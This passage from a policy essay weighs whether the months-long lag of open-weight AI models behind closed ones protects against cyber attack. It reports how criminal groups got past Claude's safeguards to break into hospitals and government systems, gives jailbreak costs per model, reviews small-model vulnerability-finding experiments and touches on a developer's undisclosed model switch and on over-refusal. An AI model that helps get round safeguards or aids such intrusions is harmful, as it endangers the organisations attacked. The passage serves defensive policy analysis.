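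The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) adds that restricting a model does not contain its capability. It reports that within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. If so, open-weight models were hardly behind at finding flaws. But an attacker also has to exploit the flaws, and GLM-5.3 later matched a leading closed model at finding them while remaining well behind at exploiting them.

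R Street also points to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs over 96 per cent of the world's top million servers, as evidence that public scrutiny makes software more resilient. The comparison only partly fits. A programmer can read Linux's source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and most open-weight developers do not publish the training data that might help explain them. The developer of a closed model can also fix it for every user at once, while Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model reaches only the people who adopt it. Access to weights clearly helps researchers study a model, but it doesn't follow that the model is safer in an attacker's hands.

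### Restriction as concentration of power

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting advanced models has two drawbacks. It concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and it directs money and attention to keeping attackers out rather than to repairing weak systems.

Its main evidence is a sequence of events in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos whose safeguards passed risky requests to an older model. At first, Anthropic did not tell users about the switch when a request looked like distillation, but after AI researchers objected, it apologised and made the switch visible. On 12 June, after Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complex to apply and withdrew both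 models entirely. The Stimson Center concluded that governments could use safety rules as political leverage, and that the episode showed foreign countries they could lose access to American AI at any time.

The article concedes that "temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos". It objects to treating restriction as a lasting solution because it predicts an open model with the same abilities within a year. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it mainly argues against longer and wider restrictions.

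Its evidence is better on power than on neglected defences. It cites a proposed $700 million cut to the American cyber security agency, CISA, but does not show that the effort spent on restrictions caused the cut. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest instead that defences are neglected because the federal government is bad at the legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies that building resilience requires, so it prefers measures the executive can take alone. If they are right, dropping the restrictions would not by itself produce the missing defences.

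### Too short to prepare

Safety-minded pessimists think the other sceptics underestimate the danger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026), a post by one of these pessimists, criticises Dario Amodei for leaving open models out of a long essay on AI risk. It argues that most of the defences Amodei proposes depend on keeping control of the weights, and that closed models' lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to make up for losing that control. The European think tank CEPS (2026) similarly warned that restraint by closed developers works only until open models catch up.

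The post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and disagrees with the post's argument. He thought that a small lab might publish a model in 2028 that matched a closed model from early 2027, but that by then far more powerful closed systems would probably detect and stop any terrorist who used it. The post replies that this would take worldwide surveillance, which no country could realistically impose alone. The disagreement is about how quickly a lead in capability can become a working defence. A year is plenty on Kokotajlo's assumptions, but the post points out that AI could already help with biological weapons while the powerful closed systems he expected did not yet exist.

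Some people who share these fears want much stronger controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose paper Toner criticised, would lock down model weights. But the February post does not support regulating open models today, and recommends spending the remaining time looking for alternatives.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI takeover, is neutral as well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), written after an industry letter supporting open models, he relies on the lag for protection against takeover. He argues that if closed models are safe and open ones are not, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. For misuse, he expects governments to ban open models after the first serious harm, and thinks campaigning for a ban beforehand would waste political capital. Özcan and colleagues worry about the same sequence,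 because a major incident could turn the public against openness.

Alexander's plan requires the first harm to be small. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that an early attack with few deaths would prompt action. He admits that attacks are rare enough, and progress fast enough, that none might happen in between. Even if one did, a ban would not remove the copies of models already in circulation, so it would work only if none of those models could help cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

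### Keeping the window and rejecting the ban

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who champions open models, opposes bans on them but values the lag. In April 2026, people alarmed by Mythos Preview argued that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready before an open equivalent arrived. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert replied that they were basing a broad policy on too many unknowns. He also called it "a total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed capability. He wrote that the delay lets people watch the frontier while a useful open ecosystem survives.

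He argued that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology, and that outsiders need strong open models to judge the danger when a single company controls the best closed one. He also thought the cost of hardware would keep a model of Mythos's size out of most attackers' reach. In July, in *6 months to live for open models*, he added that an American ban would not stop criminals from using models published elsewhere, so only a global agreement could limit open models. He was still willing to consider regulating specific capabilities if open models kept pace in cyber skills and defences stayed weak.

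These views are compatible while the lag lasts. Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. However, AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills is already around the short end of his range, and the newest estimate for general ability is well below it. If open developers keep catching up, Lambert will have to choose between keeping the delay he values and supporting the open releases that end it.

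He also pointed to two earlier alarms that passed. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 because of fears about misuse, and a second wave of alarm followed the release of GPT-4 in 2023. But these cases are weak evidence about cyber attacks, because much of the earlier fear concerned disinformation, which, as Lambert notes, had different bottlenecks. He describes the danger from GPT-4 as more hypothetical and the danger to computer systems as "far more tangible".

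The evidence of ability is also more direct this time. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered an unknown software vulnerability in 2024, and the number of reported discoveries stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Opus 4.6 then found more than 500, and Anthropic reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious ones. These totals partly reflect how hard people looked, and finding a vulnerability is only part of an attack. But it is a part attackers have to do, so the totals are evidence about the threat itself.

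Not all the earlier alarms were false. Lambert accepts that open image models have already crossed a red line by enabling sexual deepfakes, a case in which Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk. Lack of skill had been the main obstacle to making these images, and the models removed it. The implications for cyber attacks depend on whether lack of skill is the main obstacle there too, and what happened after the GPT-2 warning cannot settle that.

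### Where the objections conflict

If the safeguards on closed models can be bypassed, one response is to restrict those models too. Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had a truly dangerous capability, the only coherent course would be to keep it off any service that customers can query directly. The American government reasoned similarly in June, when it restricted Fable and Mythos in response to a jailbreak. A sceptic who wants weak safeguards to count in favour of open release has to show that they are so weak that publishing the weights would add almost no risk. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) supports much of the case for openness but doubts this step. It compares imperfect safeguards to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

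The claim that models help attackers little also raises a problem, because they may then help defenders little too. In the formula for the value of a lag, a low b shrinks the first term. If models were equally unhelpful to defenders, G and C would also be small and V would be close to zero, so the lag would have almost no benefit but would also do almost no harm to security. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by treating each danger separately. They think models help both sides in cyber security but help defenders more, while in biology they think the main obstacles are materials, equipment and practical skill. Their position is consistent, but it prevents them from dismissing the lag in cyber skills by arguing that models don't matter there.

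A window that is too short can be lengthened or abandoned. The choice depends on whether anyone could enforce a longer window, which Lambert doubts without a global agreement, and on what defenders would do with the extra time. Aspen Digital found that discovering flaws faster has not led to faster repair, which suggests that extra months would achieve little until organisations can repair flaws faster.

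The table shows which other pairs of objections one person can consistently hold.

| Objections | Can one hold both? |
|---|---|
| Closed safeguards leak, and a few months is too short | Yes. Leaks make the useful part of the lag even shorter. But both objections also fit a call for stricter controls. |
| Openness protects, and restriction concentrates power | Yes. Both favour release. |
| Closed safeguards leak, and restriction concentrates power | Yes, if the restrictions bind law-abiding users while determined attackers get round them. |
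| Models add little to attackers, and a few months is too short | Not about the same threat. If models add little, there is little to prepare for. |
| Defenders need open models, and a few months is too short | Yes, but a lag too short to prepare in also keeps defenders waiting only briefly. The first objection then counts mostly against an imposed delay. |

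## Whether safeguards on closed models hold during the lag

The time-window argument assumes that attackers struggle to use a dangerous capability while only closed models have it. Some sceptics think attackers have little difficulty. If criminals can get a closed model to help them soon after its release, they gain the capability at about the same time as defenders, and the release of an equivalent open model some months later changes little.

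This objection concerns s, the share of model-dependent attacks that closed access stops, in the formula for the value of a lag. If s were zero, the believer's V would fall from 18 to 3, and the lag's only benefit would be the defences built during it. Even 3 would be too high, because attackers would have the same model from the first day and would exploit some flaws before anyone repaired them.

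### Attacks that got through

The best field evidence comes from a study that the security company CrowdStrike published on 21 October 2026. It describes four hacking groups, active between May and August, that used AI agents, which are models run in software that lets them take a series of actions towards a goal. The groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with models from DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. All four got past the models' safeguards. The table combines that summary with details from kv.by's Russian-language account of the study, *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*.

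| Group's language | Skill | AI used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English | Higher | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Broke into at least 15 Argentine health organisations and apparently stole medical records from at least one |
| Chinese | Higher | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Broke into government bodies in Brazil and Colombia |
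| Russian | Lower | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | Stole data on corporate customers from an American software supplier |
| Indonesian | Lowest | Claude Code | Broke into several Indonesian government domains, one Bangladeshi one and some private companies |

The first two groups had built sophisticated harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and guides it through a long task. The other two had simple harnesses and still broke into "numerous organizations", according to a passage of the study quoted in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). CrowdStrike concluded that the budget for tokens limits such campaigns more than the difficulty of the engineering does.

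The Indonesian-speaking attacker is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes safeguards will at least stop amateurs. The attacker knew little about security and relied on 819 ready-made sets of instructions from public repositories, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). CrowdStrike judged, with moderate confidence, that AI agents may be turning basic intrusion into a commodity. It also expects that within 12 months unskilled attackers could run campaigns on the scale of those run by organised criminals or state-linked groups.

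How far this supports the objection depends on which models the groups used. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that in almost all cases they chose older versions over the most advanced ones. The group that attacked Argentine hospitals used both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had already matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. Perfect safeguards on Opus 4.5 would have denied the group little, because the lag had already ended for many of the relevant skills.

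The Chinese-speaking group is better evidence for the sceptics. It relied mainly on Opus 4.8, a later version than Opus 4.6, the strongest closed model that the open GLM-5.2 had matched in AISI's tests. If no downloadable model was as good as Opus 4.8 at the time, the group was getting help during the lag that closed access is supposed to prevent.

However, none of the groups needed the abilities that caused the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said that the groups exploited no new vulnerabilities. They used the speed of AI to attack large numbers of systems that had common, preventable weaknesses. The study therefore shows that attackers could misuse ordinary closed models at scale, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could have got Mythos-level help.

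Stronger safeguards and tighter access may have kept the groups from using the newest models, in which case s was high where it mattered most. The groups may instead have avoided those models to save money, which would have the opposite implication. Meyers favoured the second explanation and noted that legitimate users also turn to older models as costs rise. Nothing published about the four groups rules out either explanation.

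The groups also had open models available but mostly used Claude. The benefit of using Claude evidently outweighed the effort of getting past its safeguards. Not every attacker prefers Claude, though. In October, a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda ran a large campaign mainly on DeepSeek, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), while a separate attacker used Claude agents against South Korean banks.

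### The attackers nobody saw

CrowdStrike could study these four groups because they had all left their AI systems exposed on the open web, so the sample probably leans towards careless groups. It may also misrepresent the mix of models in use, since a group that hides its servers well might also prefer to run an open model privately.

The larger problem is that the study includes only attackers who got help. Estimating s also requires counting the people who gave up after a closed model refused to help them, and CrowdStrike had no way to find them. If four of five groups that tried to misuse Claude had succeeded, s would be 0.2, but if four of 400 had succeeded, it would be 0.99. The four break-in campaigns are consistent with both figures, and only the developers can see the failed attempts.

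An earlier case has the same limitation but also shows an advantage of closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign it tracked as GTG-1002. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, which draws on Anthropic's account, says the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The safeguards did not stop the attackers from getting help, but Anthropic could see what they were doing because their requests passed through its service. If they had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen those requests.

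The June jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to the government's restrictions and Anthropic's withdrawal of the model. Amazon had reported a weakness rather than an attack. The episode supports the sceptics because a leading developer's safeguards could be bypassed within days or weeks of release. It also shows how quickly the developer of a closed model can end access for everyone.

### What expert testers found

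AISI has found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it has tested. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a range of harmful requests instead of just one. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, so the effort needed to find one matters more than how many individual requests a model refuses.

The effort needed to jailbreak some models has risen sharply. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, and reported a 40-fold increase in the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a rise from minutes to several hours. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, gave the underlying figures in a talk as ten minutes for the older model and seven hours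 for the newer one.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of harm. In the same talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harmful requests. Developers had focused mostly on a narrow set of biological dangers. Sceptics who cite the ten minutes and defenders of closed models who cite the five hours may both be right about the same model.

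Davies also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributed the gains in resistance to effort and investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers around the model. If he is right, protection will not improve automatically as models do, and a developer can reach the frontier with weak safeguards.

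Cyber safeguards did less well in a test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the model's safeguards the company's strongest set to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those involving long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

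GPT-5.5 was one of the two models behind the jump in cyber capability that spring, so this result bears more directly on the time-window argument than CrowdStrike's study does. A team able to repeat AISI's work would be delayed by less than a day, while the lag lasts months. Few criminals have AISI's expertise, though, and its testers presumably did not risk losing their accounts partway through. But AISI had announced an automated method for defeating the best-defended systems in February 2026, which suggests that expertise may become less of a constraint.

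The most useful comparison between developers comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four closed models under identical conditions. The researchers built a toolkit that generated attacks automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyber or biology. They then estimated how much an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

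*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break, at $58 for an attack that worked in every field and $24 for cyber alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the price for Grok 4.5.

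These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. With real expertise, attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI also tested a set of common attacks and held some others back, so a model that survived may still have weaknesses. For example, Fable 5 withstood the attacks in results published in late July, although Amazon had reported a jailbreak in June. Anthropic may have fixed that weakness in between, or FAR.AI's attacks may not have tested it.

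FAR.AI found that every weakness in the two cheaper models was of a known type that other developers already defend against. The $58 price therefore reflects the defences xAI had chosen to deploy, not the best that closed safeguards can do. But an attacker refused by Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, so the strength of Fable 5's safeguards makes no difference for any task that Grok 4.5 can do well enough.

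### What a leaky safeguard still does

Defenders of the time-window argument can fairly reply that a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be worth having. If an attacker gets past a closed model's refusals, the developer can still ban the account, fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

Repair matters because a group can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak over every attack it makes before the developer blocks it. If the group spends P dollars finding a universal jailbreak and uses it in n attacks, the safeguard adds P/n dollars to the cost of each attack. If P is $58, the added cost is trivial even for a single attack. AISI reports that a long run of Opus 4.5 on its simulated company network cost about $85 in tokens alone. If P is $14,000, a group that attacked 15 hospitals with the same jailbreak would pay about $930 for each. If the developer blocked the jailbreak after every attack,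 the group would pay $14,000 each time, which might well deter a small criminal operation with modest takings but would matter little to a spy agency.

There is decent evidence that developers repair weaknesses. AISI reported that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities in their safeguards and led to fixes. But most of this evidence concerns weaknesses that friendly testers reported. A criminal group will keep a working jailbreak secret, so the developer has to discover it by monitoring.

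How well monitoring works is much less clear. Anthropic detected GTG-1002. In the case of the four groups, CrowdStrike found the exposed servers. Anthropic gave WIRED no comment before publication, so it isn't publicly known whether the company had noticed the groups or banned any of them. At least 15 health organisations had already lost control of systems. Mynavi News reports that CrowdStrike also found that AI agents often reach their goal within an hour, so a ban that takes a day will often come too late to stop the current attack, though it may prevent the next one.

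Bans are also less effective when an attacker has other means of access or other tools. The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through an intermediary service and had other AI tools ready in case it lost access. Meyers told WIRED that attackers move between models because "the models don't all have equivalent guardrails and protections, even from one company." Unless other developers are equally strict, a ban by one only delays the attacker somewhat and perhaps forces them to use a worse model.

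Withdrawing a model cannot fail in these ways, but it is far more disruptive. When Anthropic took down Fable 5 and Mythos in June, it cut off hospitals and security companies along with everyone else. A developer can do that once or twice in an emergency, but not each time somebody finds a jailbreak, since AISI has found one in every system.

### How much weaker open safeguards are

The reply depends on the difference between closed and open models, so the flaws in closed models' safeguards need to be compared with those in open models' safeguards. The difference is large in every available test. AISI wrote that its recent evaluations of open models were "largely unimpeded" by safeguards. Davies said the open models his team had tested were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

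SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested an open model, GLM-5.2, and a closed one, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biological tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

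That striking contrast is easy to overread, because refusal counts measure how a model responds to requests for dangerous help, not how long its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. Opus 4.7 stopped SaferAI's researchers from completing a test, but its successor, Opus 4.8, helped hackers break into government systems in two countries. Frequent refusals can also hinder honest users most, including the defenders the lag is meant to help.

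The results on both kinds of model fit together better when set side by side:

| Model | Access | Tester | What the tester found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | FAR.AI | No universal jailbreak; estimated cost above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak after six hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | SaferAI | Refused too often to complete the cyber test |
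| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | FAR.AI | Universal jailbreak for about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | FAR.AI | Universal jailbreak for about $58 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | AISI | Occasional refusals, which hardly slowed the testers |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | SaferAI | No refusals |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | AISI and CAISI | No refusals on exploits and network attacks |

Grok 4.5 is closed, but for an attacker with $58 to spend, it is closer to GLM-5.2 than to Fable 5. The remaining advantage of keeping it closed is that its developer can monitor use and fix the safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made a related point, that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

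Attackers who use open models also don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because other people have done it and shared the results. Alger (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", and that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Those totals cover models of every size and downloads for every purpose, so they don't measure the number of attackers. They do show that a novice can choose from many models without refusals and needs no expertise to get one. Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies, whereas a jailbreak shared among users of a closed model may stop working the next week.

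### What this implies for the share stopped

The value of s combines two things, refusal and detection. Let r be the share of attackers whom refusals turn away for good, and d the share of the rest whom the developer catches before they do harm. Then

s = r + (1 − r)d

If r is 0.5 and d is 0.2, refusals stop half the attackers and monitoring stops a fifth of the rest, so s is 0.6, the believer's figure. If r is 0.2 and d is 0.125, s is 0.3, the sceptic's figure. These inputs are invented, because no developer has published the number of attackers it turned away for good. But the tests and field cases give some evidence of what raises or lowers r and d.

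Skill lowers r. FAR.AI found that expertise gave access to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models, and AISI's experts have always got past the safeguards eventually. A group that can build a sophisticated harness can probably also spend a few days getting past safeguards. Skill may lower d too, since experienced hackers are used to hiding and to replacing accounts they lose. Even the sceptic's 0.3 looks optimistic for such groups when they attack with models on general release.

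The evidence on novices is mixed. Most people don't know how to find a universal jailbreak and would have to rely on one that someone else had shared. The more widely a jailbreak is shared, the more likely the developer is to hear of it and block it, so novices should lose access sooner than experts who keep their methods private. But the Indonesian-speaking attacker had little training and still got Claude Code to break into government systems. That single case proves that novices can get through but not how often they do, so the believer's 0.6 is still possible for novices using the best-defended models. For novices using a model as weakly defended as Grok 4.5, it is hard to see how s could be near that high.

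If s is higher for novices than for experts, counting the attackers stopped overstates what closed access achieves. Suppose that eight attackers in ten are novices, with an s of 0.6, and two are experts, with an s of 0.2. Closed access then stops 52 per cent of attackers, but if each expert does five times as much damage as a novice, it prevents only 38 per cent of the damage. This matters most to people who fear a few catastrophic attacks by capable groups, and less to those who, like Ee and Kraprayoon, worry that cheap AI will lead large numbers of unskilled attackers to target organisations that nobody previously bothered to attack.

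How well safeguards hold also depends on the kind of harm. Developers have invested most in blocking biological misuse, and in the one model for which Davies gave both figures, the safeguards took about 30 times longer to break for biology than for other harms. Requests to find flaws in software are also harder to judge, because defenders make the same requests every day. So s is probably higher for biology than for cyber attacks, at least with developers that have made this investment. Grok 4.5's safeguards failed in every field that FAR.AI tested.

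The strength of safeguards, s, also changes during the lag. A new capability may appear first in a well-guarded closed model, then in a poorly guarded one, and only later in an open one. In a hypothetical case, the poorly guarded model arrives two months after the first, and the open model four months after that. If s is 0.6 for the first two months and 0.2 for the next four, it averages 0.33 over the six-month lag. The measured gap between the best closed model and the best open one would still be six months, although the strong protection lasted only two.

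Mythos Preview avoided much of this problem because Anthropic never put it on general release. A criminal without an account can't try to get around its safeguards, and would have to steal access or persuade an approved organisation to misuse the model. The sceptics' evidence concerns models that anyone can pay to use, so it doesn't show that s is low for a model restricted to selected defenders. It does suggest that the protected part of the lag may end when a similar closed model is generally released, well before anyone publishes the weights of a comparable open model.

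Low values of s also weaken the case for delaying open models longer. With the believer's other assumptions, each extra month postpones 3 attacks when s is 0.6 and 1 attack when s is 0.2. Requiring every closed developer to match the safeguards on Fable 5 would raise s without delaying open models. FAR.AI's results suggest that the necessary defences already exist.

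## Whether the capability gap decides who can attack

The date on which an open model catches up with the closed frontier matters less if attackers can already do the work with weaker models, or if few of them can afford to run the stronger one. Sceptics have made both claims since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If small open models with a good harness are enough, defenders' window to prepare has already closed, but if a frontier-size model is too expensive for most attackers to run, part of that window remains after its weights are released.

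### AISLE's experiment

The first claim rests largely on an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, published the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of Anthropic's announcement. He took two of the flaws Mythos had found and gave the relevant code to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

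The better-known flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. When a FreeBSD file server receives a certain kind of request, it copies its credential into a 128-byte space with only 96 bytes free. The code accepts credentials of up to 400 bytes, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end and overwrite data that controls what the machine does next.

Fort gave each model only the function that contained this mistake. He explained that the function handled credentials from the network and that the sender set the credentials' length, then asked for a security assessment. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

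The models did worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. An attacker can crash an OpenBSD machine by sending a number that passes two checks no number should pass together. The system stores these numbers in 32 bits and compares them by subtraction, so a value about two billion away from the expected range counts as both below one limit and above a higher one. Fort's prompt hinted at this wraparound, but only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole flaw. Kimi K2 identified part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

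A reader then reported that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged the FreeBSD function as flawed after FreeBSD had repaired it. Fort gave the repaired code to most of his models, usually three times each.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Fort's grade on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
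| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

The six models with three runs each raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs, which weakens the 8-of-8 result. Three models described the right mechanism in the flawed version but called the function vulnerable every time, whether or not it was, so their verdicts were no help in telling the two versions apart.

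Fort acknowledged most of these limits. He called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and said he had not tested whether they could build a working attack. He concluded that the harness and the security expertise that goes into it matter more than the model.

### Searching a whole codebase

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Mythos search for flaws without telling it which function to examine. The model first ranked each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to test them. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

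Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. Fort's test in effect started from the successful run. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding a needle in a haystack.

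False alarms also matter far more in a search. The part of FreeBSD that AISLE later scanned has about 35,000 files. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce about 350 false reports, which someone would have to work through to find the few real flaws.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the difference directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with a plain request to find the vulnerability, and repeated each test eight times. None found either flaw reliably. The best result on FreeBSD was two successes in eight, by GPT-5.4. When Semgrep narrowed the FreeBSD test to the single function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified it as the problem all eight times. Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open-source, did so seven times.

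The whole-file test therefore doesn't show that open models are worse than closed ones, since the closed models that anyone could buy failed too. It also doesn't show that those models couldn't find the flaws with a better harness. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, which it had missed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tests. Scanning a file cost Vidoc less than $30. The R Street Institute cited Vidoc as evidence for open-weight models, but both models named in Vidoc's results, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are closed.

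AISLE responded by searching a whole codebase. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple program. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on where untrusted data enters, a second call looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to reject false findings. Fort ran it for ten hours on all 35,000 FreeBSD files. That run, a scan of OpenBSD and his other tests cost under $100 in total.

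Hundreds of findings passed the program's own checks. Fort took the 30 to 40 that the program rated most likely to be real and reviewed them with AI coding assistants. Some were real and previously unknown, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws without hints. However, the model that scanned FreeBSD, GPT-5.4-nano, is closed. Fort tested open models only on selected files, where GPT-OSS-120b found the original FreeBSD flaw in three out of three runs and Qwen3-32B found it in one.

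In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent blogger clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the famous flaw. Both runs missed it. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, Gemma 4 31B found the flaw in all 17 tries and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14, so the first misses were partly bad luck.

The false alarms were harder to get rid of. Of the 30 findings Gemma's first run marked as valid, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of Mythos's candidate flaws and judged 90.8 per cent of them real. The two figures come from different software, but the difference is large. clearbluejar then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which cut the 30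 findings to five. All of this work cost about $12. The author sells a course on such methods, but has published the code and results for others to check.

Other tests confirm that small models can find many kinds of flaw once they are told where to look. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), AISLE took 95 flaws that its own system had discovered and told a simple scanner which files to examine. The best of ten small models found 65 of them. Because AISLE had found all 95 with AI, the set probably leaves out the kinds of flaw that AI tends to miss. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reports that an open-weight model outscored Mythos, at $4.29 a run, on one type of web flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. But Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many types of flaw at once.

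AISLE has an obvious interest in persuading customers that they don't need Mythos. A later sales piece, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claims that the company matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Public records partly support this claim, since at the time they credited AISLE and Anthropic with three FreeBSD flaws each. But specialists built AISLE's commercial system, so its record reveals little about what an attacker could do with nano-analyzer. The piece also explicitly does not claim that AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits.

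### From a flaw to a working attack

A flaw is a mistake in a program, and an exploit is an attack that uses the mistake to gain something, such as control of the machine. Many flaws never become exploits, because modern systems have defences that turn what would have been a successful intrusion into a harmless crash. An attacker may have to find where the program keeps its data in memory, change that data, and then make the program run the attacker's own instructions. Each step can require another flaw.

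The FreeBSD case was unusually easy because several of these defences did not apply. Fort told seven of his models this and asked how they would proceed, and all seven chose the right general technique. But the attacker's instructions took up more than 1,000 bytes and would not fit in the space available. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos solved this without help by spreading the instructions over six requests. None of Fort's models suggested that. Several proposed other ways round the limit, but Fort did not test them.

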